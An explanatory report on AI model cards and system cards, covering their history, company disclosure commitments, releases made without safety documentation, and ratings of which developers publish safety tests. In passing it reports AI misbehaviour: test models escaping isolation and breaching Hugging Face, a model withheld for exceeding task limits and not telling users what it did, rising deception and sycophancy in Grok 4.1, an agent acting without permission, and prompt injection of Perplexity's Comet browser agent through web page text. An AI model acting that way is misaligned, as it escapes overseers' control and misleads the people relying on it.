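# Missing model cards and system cards: what AI safety disclosures should contain and who checks them

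## What model cards and system cards are

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a trained AI model, giving the model's purpose, test results and known limits. A system card is longer and also covers the product around the model, including its filters, usage rules and monitoring, and tests of whether people could use it to cause serious harm. Both are disclosure documents, as are the transparency reports that some laws now require.

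OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publish system cards when they launch major models. Outsiders depend on these documents because most of the strongest models run only on the companies' own servers, where nobody else can examine their internals. Companies began publishing cards voluntarily, and they have released some powerful models with no card, or with a card that reported no safety tests.

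### The original proposal

Nine researchers, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which they presented at a conference on fairness in January 2019. The paper started from a problem in face recognition. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that the errors disproportionately affected darker-skinned women. These faults were discovered only after the products were in use. Electronics makers had long supplied datasheets showing how a component behaves under different conditions, but people choosing a machine-learning model had little information of this kind.

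The proposed remedy was a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

- Model details: who built the model, when, which version it is, what type, and under what licence.
- Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope.
- Factors: the groups of people, the instruments and the conditions across which performance may vary.
- Metrics: the measures of performance, and the reasons for choosing them.
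- Evaluation data: the datasets used for testing, and why the developer picked them.
- Training data: the same information where possible, or at least how different groups are represented.
- Quantitative analyses: the results for each factor alone and for factors in combination.
- Ethical considerations: sensitive data, foreseeable harms, and what the developer did about them.
- Caveats and recommendations: remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data.

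The paper puts the most emphasis on breaking down results by group, since a good average can hide a bad result for some people. It includes a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When that model labelled a face as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A second sample card compares an early and a later version of a model that scores online comments for toxicity. The early version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did better. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with every new release.

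A card was meant to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the foreseeable benefits outweighed the foreseeable risks, so the card did not have to justify the release. Developers could keep proprietary training methods secret and give only basic facts about training data they could not share.

The sample models each did one narrow thing, and the template reflects that. According to *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, the 2019 format has a place for ethical considerations but no dedicated structure for safety evaluations or risk assessments. That gap matters much more for a model that can write working attack code than it did for a smile detector.

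### From the model to the system

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran into a different limit of model cards. A feed or search page usually combines several models with ordinary software and human reviewers. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that might help flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. A card for the classifier alone would not show how a particular product uses it.

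Meta's first system card, a pilot published in February 2022, covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, the technical paper behind it by Procope, Cheema and colleagues, describes the format. The card opens with an overview page and a diagram of the system's components. From there, readers can click through to the model card for each model in the system, and can follow a sample input step by step to see how the system produces a ranking.

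Fortune (2023) reported that Meta announced 22 system cards in June 2023 for the ranking systems of its two main platforms. The cards explained to ordinary users why a certain post had appeared, a very different purpose from reporting on dangerous abilities. Still, Procope and colleagues had already identified two difficulties that also applied to the later documents. Engineers retrain or replace parts of a system, so its card goes out of date unless somebody updates it by hand. Detail that helps an honest reader may also help an attacker, so the paper suggested giving different readers different levels of access.

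### Safety reports at launch

OpenAI adopted the name for a different kind of document. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, published in March 2023, covers twelve areas of risk, from false statements and privacy to cyberattacks and the spread of weapons. A footnote credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration, and explains that the analysis often includes measures outside the model, such as use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

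The testing was different in kind from what Mitchell and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts, in fields including chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, to try to make the model misbehave, a practice known as red teaming. It compared an early version of GPT-4, which had few safeguards, with the version it launched. It also let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, run a preliminary test of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked the examples in the card to illustrate particular problems, and that its experts came mostly from English-speaking Western countries.

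The GPT-4 card ran to about 60 pages. Three years later, in April 2026, Anthropic released a card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. That card was 244 pages long, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026).

According to its table of contents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model devotes about 90 pages to alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its makers intend, including whether it cheats on tasks or hides what it has done. Nearly 40 more cover the welfare of the model itself, a subject about which Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain. Scores on standard tests of ability, the part closest to the old model card, take up about 15. Other chapters cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Outside groups, including government bodies, contributed their own tests.

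The card also has a chapter on how Anthropic decided what to do with the model. The company gave Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners, for defensive security work, and this was the first time it had published a system card for a model it was not releasing generally. In the original proposal, the release decision came before the card and was not part of it, but by 2026 readers could expect the card to explain that decision.

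These documents still change after publication, as Procope and colleagues expected. A day after the Mythos Preview card appeared, Anthropic removed a quotation that it had attributed to the wrong model. A later card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, appeared on June 9 and needed a round of corrections within two days. The two versions it covers also show why it is useful to describe the system. Fable is for general use and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos is for restricted use, and a card that covered only the underlying model would miss much of that difference.

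The terms "model card" and "system card" have never had settled meanings. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to an engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car, and uses "system card" for a description of the whole system. Yet it notes that Google publishes "model cards" for its Gemini models, and that Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" that serve as system cards. Google's card for Gemini 3 has sections on safety tests and severe risks, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents.

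Model cards vary even more outside the leading companies. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, together with the documentation of five leading companies. They counted 947 different section names, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. More than 90 of the 100 Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, while about 65 covered safety evaluation, often superficially. No authoritative standard sets what a card must contain, so it is hard to compare developers' safety claims.

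### Terms used in the safety reports

Modern system cards lean on a vocabulary that the 2019 template did not have.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a certain level. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Mythos Preview card was the first written under its third version. Under that version, when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in its last general risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

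A threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a model crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds if it speeds up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In practice, whether a model has crossed a threshold is often a judgement that the company makes about its own product. Frameworks also do not settle every decision, and Anthropic was explicit that its policy had not required it to hold Mythos Preview back.

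A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. It may be a set of automated questions, a session in which specialists probe the model, or an "uplift trial", which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Testers often run these evaluations on a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, because refusals would hide much of what the model can do.

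An open-weight model has parameters, the numbers that training produces, that anyone can download and run. This changes what a developer can promise in the model's card. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests and cut off abusers. Those protections don't cover downloaded copies, which users can also retrain to remove the model's refusals. However, outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking permission.

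### The promises of 2023 and 2024

A few companies made a habit of publishing safety results when the GPT-4 card came out, and by the time of the Mythos Preview card, many had promised governments they would do so.

The first set of promises came on July 21, 2023, when the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", including the safety evaluations they had carried out, significant limits on performance, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. They had to report on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that publishing the results was responsible, and the scope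 included only models more powerful overall than the leading ones of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI (the maker of Grok, now called SpaceXAI) and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for severe risks, before the next summit, in France. They also promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these measures, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They were to share what they could not publish with trusted bodies such as their home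 governments.

The Seoul commitments were signed by companies in China, the Gulf, South Korea and France that had not signed the White House commitments, but they called for less model documentation. The White House commitments called for a report with each significant release. Under the Seoul commitments, companies had to be open about their framework and how they applied it, but there was no mention of a card for each model. A company that signed only in Seoul, as xAI did, could release a model without a card and still argue that it had kept to the letter of what it signed.

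### What accountability requires

Neither set of promises carried a penalty, which raises the question of whether a company that makes them is answerable to anyone. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) offers a useful test. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where people used the word "accountability" for almost anything good. He defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. His seven elements condense into four parts: the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions, the forum can pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

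Under this definition, publishing a system card does not by itself make a company accountable. Bovens treats openness, which gives a forum information, as a precondition for accountability. He insists that informing the general public is not enough, because nobody in particular has the job of scrutinising the information. However, the obligation can be informal or even self-imposed, so a voluntary promise to publish can meet the first part of the definition.

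If the developer publishes no document, that first part fails. A regulator or customer has no account to question, which leaves little basis for the other parts. The third part fails when nobody checks the document, because the forum can judge the company's conduct only by the company's own figures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in their original proposal. They wrote that a card's accuracy relies on the integrity of its creators, and they doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading results, whether intended or not. They recommended third-party audits and adversarial testing alongside the cards.

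Bovens holds that a sanction need only be possible, and that it may come from someone other than the person who found the fault. For example, an ombudsman exposes waste, and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. Outside researchers who find an error in a system card are in much the same position as the ombudsman, since they can publish it but cannot fine anyone. Bovens also counts damaging publicity as a consequence, and for the promises of 2023 and 2024 it was nearly the only one available until legislators began to write disclosure duties into law.

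## When a document is due and how releases go without one

Before lawmakers set rules, AI companies decided for themselves when a model needed a card, and they usually tied the requirement to its release. The White House commitments covered only significant new releases of models stronger than the leading ones of the time. A company can argue that a model falls outside those terms by calling it an update, calling its launch a preview, or pointing to a stronger model it already sells.

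The company also judges whether the conditions apply. At Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, an internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviews safety assessments and makes release decisions. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments gave outsiders the power to overrule a company that thought its document was not yet due. In the spring and summer of 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each drew criticism over a major model.

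### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" label

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that the documentation was "forthcoming". According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google classed the release as "experimental". Best of AI's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), a digest of the same interview, notes that Gemini 2.0 Flash had no card either.

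Critics did not accept the label. On April 9, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the White House commitments almost certainly covered the model. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* reached the same conclusion from Google's announcement, which described the model as state-of-the-art on many benchmarks.

Google DeepMind published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after the model's launch. In the six-page card, the company promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". According to Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), he thought Google might have either released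 its most powerful model before it finished testing or adopted a new policy of holding back results until all its users had access. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate".

By May 9 Google had added results on four kinds of severe risk to the card. Its safety framework sets "alert thresholds" well below the levels at which it considers a model dangerous without extra safeguards, to give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but not the danger level. In response, Google DeepMind said it would test models more often and speed up its work on safeguards. For at least the first three weeks, users had no public document that reported this finding.

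The label has a reasonable justification, since a developer learns a lot from early users and the model may change so quickly that a card would soon describe something nobody uses. Google did replace the March version with a new one on May 6. But this argument works best when few people have access, and by mid-April Google was offering the model through two of its public services and to American college students. Google also said it had completed tests before launch, so it had something to publish.

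A model can also keep the experimental label permanently. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released the model only as an experimental one. If a card is due when a model leaves the experimental stage, no card is ever due for a model that stays there.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in mid-April 2025 and said it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In the same week, it released o3 and o4-mini, newer reasoning models that scored higher on many benchmarks, and published a safety report for them.

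Whether GPT-4.1 was exempt from the White House commitments depends on what "frontier" means. If the threshold is fixed at July 2023 models such as GPT-4, then GPT-4.1 was probably covered, since OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. If the threshold rises with the best model on the market, a company can exempt a powerful model by releasing a stronger one alongside it.

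The best argument for OpenAI's position is that safety work should go where the danger is greatest, and if the company has tested a stronger model and found its risks acceptable, a weaker one should add little risk. But o3 and o4-mini led on many benchmarks, not all, and general benchmarks are a poor guide to how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks. Safeguards also differ between models, so a weaker model that refuses fewer dangerous requests could be more useful to an attacker. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4o had found some risks, which the company judged to be below its threshold for withholding a model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold.

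OpenAI now publishes documents for much smaller changes. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated October 7, covers an update to two existing models, with sections on attempts to bypass safeguards, false statements, deception of users and conversations about mental health. Under the reasoning of April 2025, OpenAI could easily have released an update like that without a document.

### Llama 4 and Grok 4

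Meta published a card for Llama 4 in April 2025, but safety experts criticised it for being short and lacking detail. Kahn and Nolan described it as similar in length and detail to Google's six-page document.

A developer's own tests before launch matter more for an open-weight model such as Llama 4, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Meta could say in its defence that anyone who finds the Llama 4 card thin can test the model directly, but those tests come too late to affect the release. Meta has since written a longer kind of document, the Safety & Preparedness Report for a later model, Muse Spark. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of how companies argue that their models are safe, includes that report.

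xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no card and gave no reason. It did not answer questions about whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, published on July 17. Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He wrote on X that it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results.

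Hendrycks was in a position to know, so his statement is fair evidence that some tests took place, but it doesn't show how thorough they were or what they found. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked whether xAI had run the tests properly and whether the results showed a need for more safeguards. Meanwhile, users had noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI confirmed this and said it had changed the model's instructions.

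xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, more than a month after Nolan's article. It deals with two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and also gives test results on knowledge useful for biological and chemical weapons, on cyberattacks and on persuasion. xAI had thus published the kind of results that Hendrycks mentioned, but only after people had been using the model for more than a month. The later xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, covers much the same ground, with sections on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on harmful manipulation.

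### One report for several models

Google stated in its spring 2025 model cards that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, once the family was generally available. The report on the 2.5 series was out by August 1, when Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives the clearest justification for sharing results between models. Google had tested the larger Gemini 3 Pro and found that it reached none of the danger levels. Flash was less capable than Pro, so Google concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach them either. This argument is sound for a smaller model in the same family as a tested one, and repeating every test would take effort and yield little information.

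Google applied similar reasoning to newer versions, which is harder to justify. This reasoning depends on ability growing fairly smoothly, so that if one model stays below the alert threshold, models built before the next round of tests will stay below the danger level. When Google replaced the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and marked the results for weapons, AI research and deceptive behaviour as not applicable to the new version.

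On one set of 48 cybersecurity challenges, the March version solved 21 and the May version solved 22, so the assumption held up in the one area that Google checked again. Google did not test it in the other three. It had also relied on the assumption earlier, when it used its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 to conclude that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to be dangerous. Gemini 2.5 then crossed the cyber alert threshold. The early-warning system should work this way, but a report on Gemini 2.0 would have been out of date on cyber capability, which mattered most.

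Shared documentation also makes more work for the reader. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a model that Google built from Gemini 3 Flash, whose safety case rests on Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's September 2026 card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, refers readers to the Gemini 3.7 Flash card for more on known limitations.

### Fine-tuned variants

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. Bankston worried that under the one-report rule Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, even though these can behave very differently from the original model.

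Developers have a practical objection to documenting every variant, since they produce many and most differ in ways unrelated to severe harm. Google has chosen to give some of the more important variants their own cards, including Deep Think and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a computer's interface.

A parent model's test results can't stand in for a variant's when the variant is better at something dangerous. In November 2026 Google announced a version of its Gemini 4 Neon model for trusted defenders to use in cybersecurity. According to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, Google said this version set new highs on several benchmarks for finding and exploiting software flaws. Test results for ordinary Neon would understate what it can do. A developer can reasonably reuse a parent's results only after checking that the variant has not become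 stronger in the relevant areas, and some laws now use the phrase "substantially modified" to try to make this distinction.

### Agents built on documented models

An agent is an AI product that carries out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing the web, editing files or buying things. Its maker takes a model and adds tools, memory and rules about when to ask the user for permission. The underlying model's card usually covers none of these additions.

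*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first public database of AI agents, found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined fewer agents in more depth, narrowing 95 candidates to 30. Each had to be able to act with little oversight, pursue complex goals, make changes in the outside world and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, and either it or its maker had to be prominent.

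The team filled in 45 fields for each agent from public information as of December 31, 2025, and a second researcher reviewed each entry. The researchers did not test the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct mistakes, and developers of only four of the 30 agents sent substantive comments.

Eight of the fields concern safety, such as protections against harmful actions, evaluations, third-party tests and known incidents. That makes 240 entries for the 30 agents, and the team found no public information for 135 of them, or 56%. The results varied by type of agent:

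| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise agents, which automate business tasks | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, and all four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in one.

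An empty field means only that the researchers found nothing public, so a developer may have run tests and kept them private. The researchers may also have missed some documents in languages other than English, although two native Chinese speakers checked the Chinese ones. The figures changed slightly between versions. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from February 2026, puts the browser agents at 64%. These limitations don't change the overall picture much.

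Agent makers have a reasonable case for relying on the model's card. Almost all of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which those companies have tested far more thoroughly than a small firm could. Responsibility is also divided. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for instance, combine OpenAI's models with HubSpot's software and each customer's settings, so HubSpot cannot foresee every use.

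But some of the most serious faults arise in the layer that the agent maker adds. In 2025, for example, security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carry out commands, and that other attacks could extract data from services the user had connected. The damage from such an attack depends on the agent's accounts and permissions, which no model card can describe. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing specific to Comet, though Perplexity had published research on defending against this type of attack. When a system is divided among companies, it may be impossible for any one of them to write a complete card, but HubSpot could still have published the method and findings of the security test it commissioned, and it published neither.

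### Models used only inside the company

If a document is due only when a model is released, a model that stays inside the company doesn't need one. This exemption is the oldest and in some ways the most natural, because the public cannot use the model, the company may never sell it, and a detailed report on an unfinished system could help thieves or competitors.

Events in 2026 weakened that argument. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment that summer, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face. Most of the year's incidents with runaway agents came from companies' internal evaluations rather than from customers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. A model that has no card because it is unreleased can therefore harm an outside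 organisation.

OpenAI's decision in the autumn of 2026 to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a difficult case for rules that require a report only on release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within the limits of its task and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave this explanation in a statement to journalists and did not say whether it would continue testing the model internally. Withholding the model from the public avoided some risks, but such a rule would not have required OpenAI to report on the remaining ones.

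Some companies have begun to report on this stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on unreleased models and on the review before staff start using a new one. It argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misaligned behaviour is more likely to come from use inside Anthropic than from customers' use. If that is right, a rule that requires disclosure only at public release comes after much of the danger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol also has a section on internal deployment, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in his review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. However, a card published at launch can describe internal use only after it has happened.

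### Flagship releases in autumn 2026

The gaps have narrowed most for flagship models, as Google's record shows. Its initial documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long and came three weeks late. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on October 1, 2026, and made it widely available about two weeks later. Its list dates the latest version of Argon's card October 13. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accompanied the card and covers how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, what independent testers did, and whether the model could tell it was being tested. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the card has 14 pages and the safety report 217.

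Google's next model raised the question of what counts as a release. Google gave selected cybersecurity defenders access to Gemini 4 Carbon from October 28, and planned to collect feedback and refine the safeguards before a wider launch, as Help Net Security reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). A version of Google's list with entries up to November 5 has no card for Carbon. But Google didn't open the model to everyone until November 10, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), so the list doesn't show that a card was missing at general release.

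Staged access is a better reason for an exemption than the "experimental" label was in 2025, because Google actually restricted who could use Carbon. But Anthropic published a full system card for Mythos Preview while only selected partners had access, so early documentation is feasible. Early partners also have the most immediate need for it.

Faster releases now make documentation delays matter more. On November 18, Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) announced Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Neon replaced Argon, which was 48 days old. A three-week delay, like the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have left Argon undocumented for almost half of that time.

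## Which companies publish and which do not

Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI drew criticism in 2025 partly because reporters follow their launches closely. Fewer people notice when a smaller company, or one outside the United States, releases a model without safety results. Three research groups have tried to cover the field more evenly. A non-profit asked experts to grade the safety practices of nine leading AI companies, a university team scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, and a research firm counted the safety results nine Chinese companies published for individual models.

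### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition of a report card on AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators): tests for dangerous capabilities, and checks by outsiders.
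- Current harms (9): scores on safety benchmarks, privacy, past incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): how well a company's published rules identify and handle risks.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): openness about models' intended behaviour, about incidents and about policy positions.

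Most of the evidence came from public material such as system cards, research papers and news reports. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered it, as did Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition.

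Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades, though not every expert graded every area. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety organization in Beijing. The experts decided which indicators mattered most within an area. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0. Risk assessment, the area that overlaps most with a system card, therefore makes up only a sixth of the total.

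| Company | Overall score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- |
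| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded | F | D- |

The report's table gives OpenAI a C, but one passage gives it a C+. The C is probably right, because the scale sets C+ at 2.3 and the institute evidently rounds down. Even the leading companies lost marks on risk assessment, partly because none of them had commissioned an independent review of its own tests. Small differences in the overall score, such as the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba, mean little. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how much they disagreed.

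The overall score is also a poor guide to which companies publish. xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba on risk assessment and safety frameworks because it had published a framework and some test results. It still ranks below both overall, mainly because the experts gave it a failing grade on current harms, citing reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children and to "nudify" pictures of real people. The separate area scores and the evidence behind them show more clearly which companies disclose their safety tests.

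The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a weakness in its grades for those areas. It cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it finds it difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The grading scale does not reflect this difficulty. For risk assessment, an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing would receive the same F as one that never tests, even though that description may be false. Withholding information can also affect a company's information-sharing grade, because one of the indicators is whether it answered the institute's own survey.

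The grades also go out of date quickly. The institute assessed xAI on Grok 4.1, although xAI had published a card for a later model, Grok 4.20, eight weeks before the deadline for evidence. In August, Inferential Gap (2026), a newsletter, credited Z.ai with making two of the most significant safety moves by any Chinese developer so far in little more than a month. They came too late to affect its grade.

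### What the lower-ranked companies published on dangerous capabilities

For each company's flagship model, the institute recorded what the company had published about five kinds of severe risk. The four highest-ranked companies have long entries in most rows, describing the tests, the methods and usually a decision about how dangerous the model is. They have gaps too, since neither OpenAI nor Meta had published anything on manipulation for the models in the table. The entries for the other five companies are much shorter:

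| Risk | xAI (Grok 4.1) | DeepSeek (V4) | Z.ai (GLM-5) | Alibaba (Qwen 3.5 Max) | Mistral (Large 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of knowledge and laboratory skills | Nothing | Mention of testing, no details | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cyberattacks | Two benchmarks | Nothing | One benchmark score, outside any risk assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Automated AI research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
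| Scheming and misalignment | Tests of deception and sycophancy | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Manipulation | Same tests as for scheming | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

On biological and chemical weapons, xAI tested Grok 4.1's general knowledge, its understanding of scientific papers, and its ability to correct faulty laboratory protocols. It also tested genetic cloning and chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. The company compared the results with human baselines and other models, and Grok 4.1 performed about as well as Grok 4. For Z.ai, the institute noted only that the company had released the same version of GLM-5 that it had tested. Z.ai gave no details of the tests.

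xAI tested Grok 4.1's cyberattack abilities with a benchmark of hacking knowledge and with CyBench, a set of security challenges. The model performed about as well as other leading models but far worse than human experts. Z.ai's technical report gives GLM-5 a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public benchmark that measures whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software. The institute did not treat the score as a risk assessment because Z.ai had presented it as a measure of ability.

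Anthropic used the same benchmark in the cyber risk section of its Claude Opus 4.7 card. It compared the score with results from other tests and earlier models, and concluded that Opus 4.7 was roughly as capable in this area as the previous model. Z.ai had a score relevant to risk but didn't explain what it implied about that risk.

None of the five companies, including xAI, published anything on whether its model could speed up or automate AI research. One expert described xAI's assessment as having "gaping holes". To assess scheming, xAI measured how often Grok 4.1 deceived people and how readily it told them what they wanted to hear, and both had increased. It used the same tests to assess manipulation.

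Grok 4.1's card is therefore thin, but it is a safety document. Readers can compare the model with earlier versions and see that its deception got worse, a result unfavorable to xAI. They cannot learn what xAI concluded, since it did not assign the model a risk level, and the institute found no procedure at xAI linking a threshold to a release decision. Meta's report on Muse Spark is more useful here because outsiders can examine the company's reasoning and disagree with it. Meta judged that the model without safeguards reached the company's "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons, and that the safeguards lowered the remaining risk enough for release.

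Z.ai's report on GLM-5 is a technical report without safety tests. DeepSeek's documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, was similar. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety evaluations in the document that accompanied the model, but noted that DeepSeek might have run some and kept the results private. Such a report can still help outsiders, for instance by showing which abilities they should test for danger.

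The institute found nothing on any of the five risks for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. These companies may still have disclosed relevant information elsewhere. When discussing current harms, which the institute graded separately, the experts praised Alibaba for being more open than its peers about its models' tendency toward misalignment and for properly addressing an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

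### Scores for openness in general

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models with researchers from MIT and Princeton, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover much more than safety, including training data, basic facts about the model, and what happens after release. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers collected the information themselves and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

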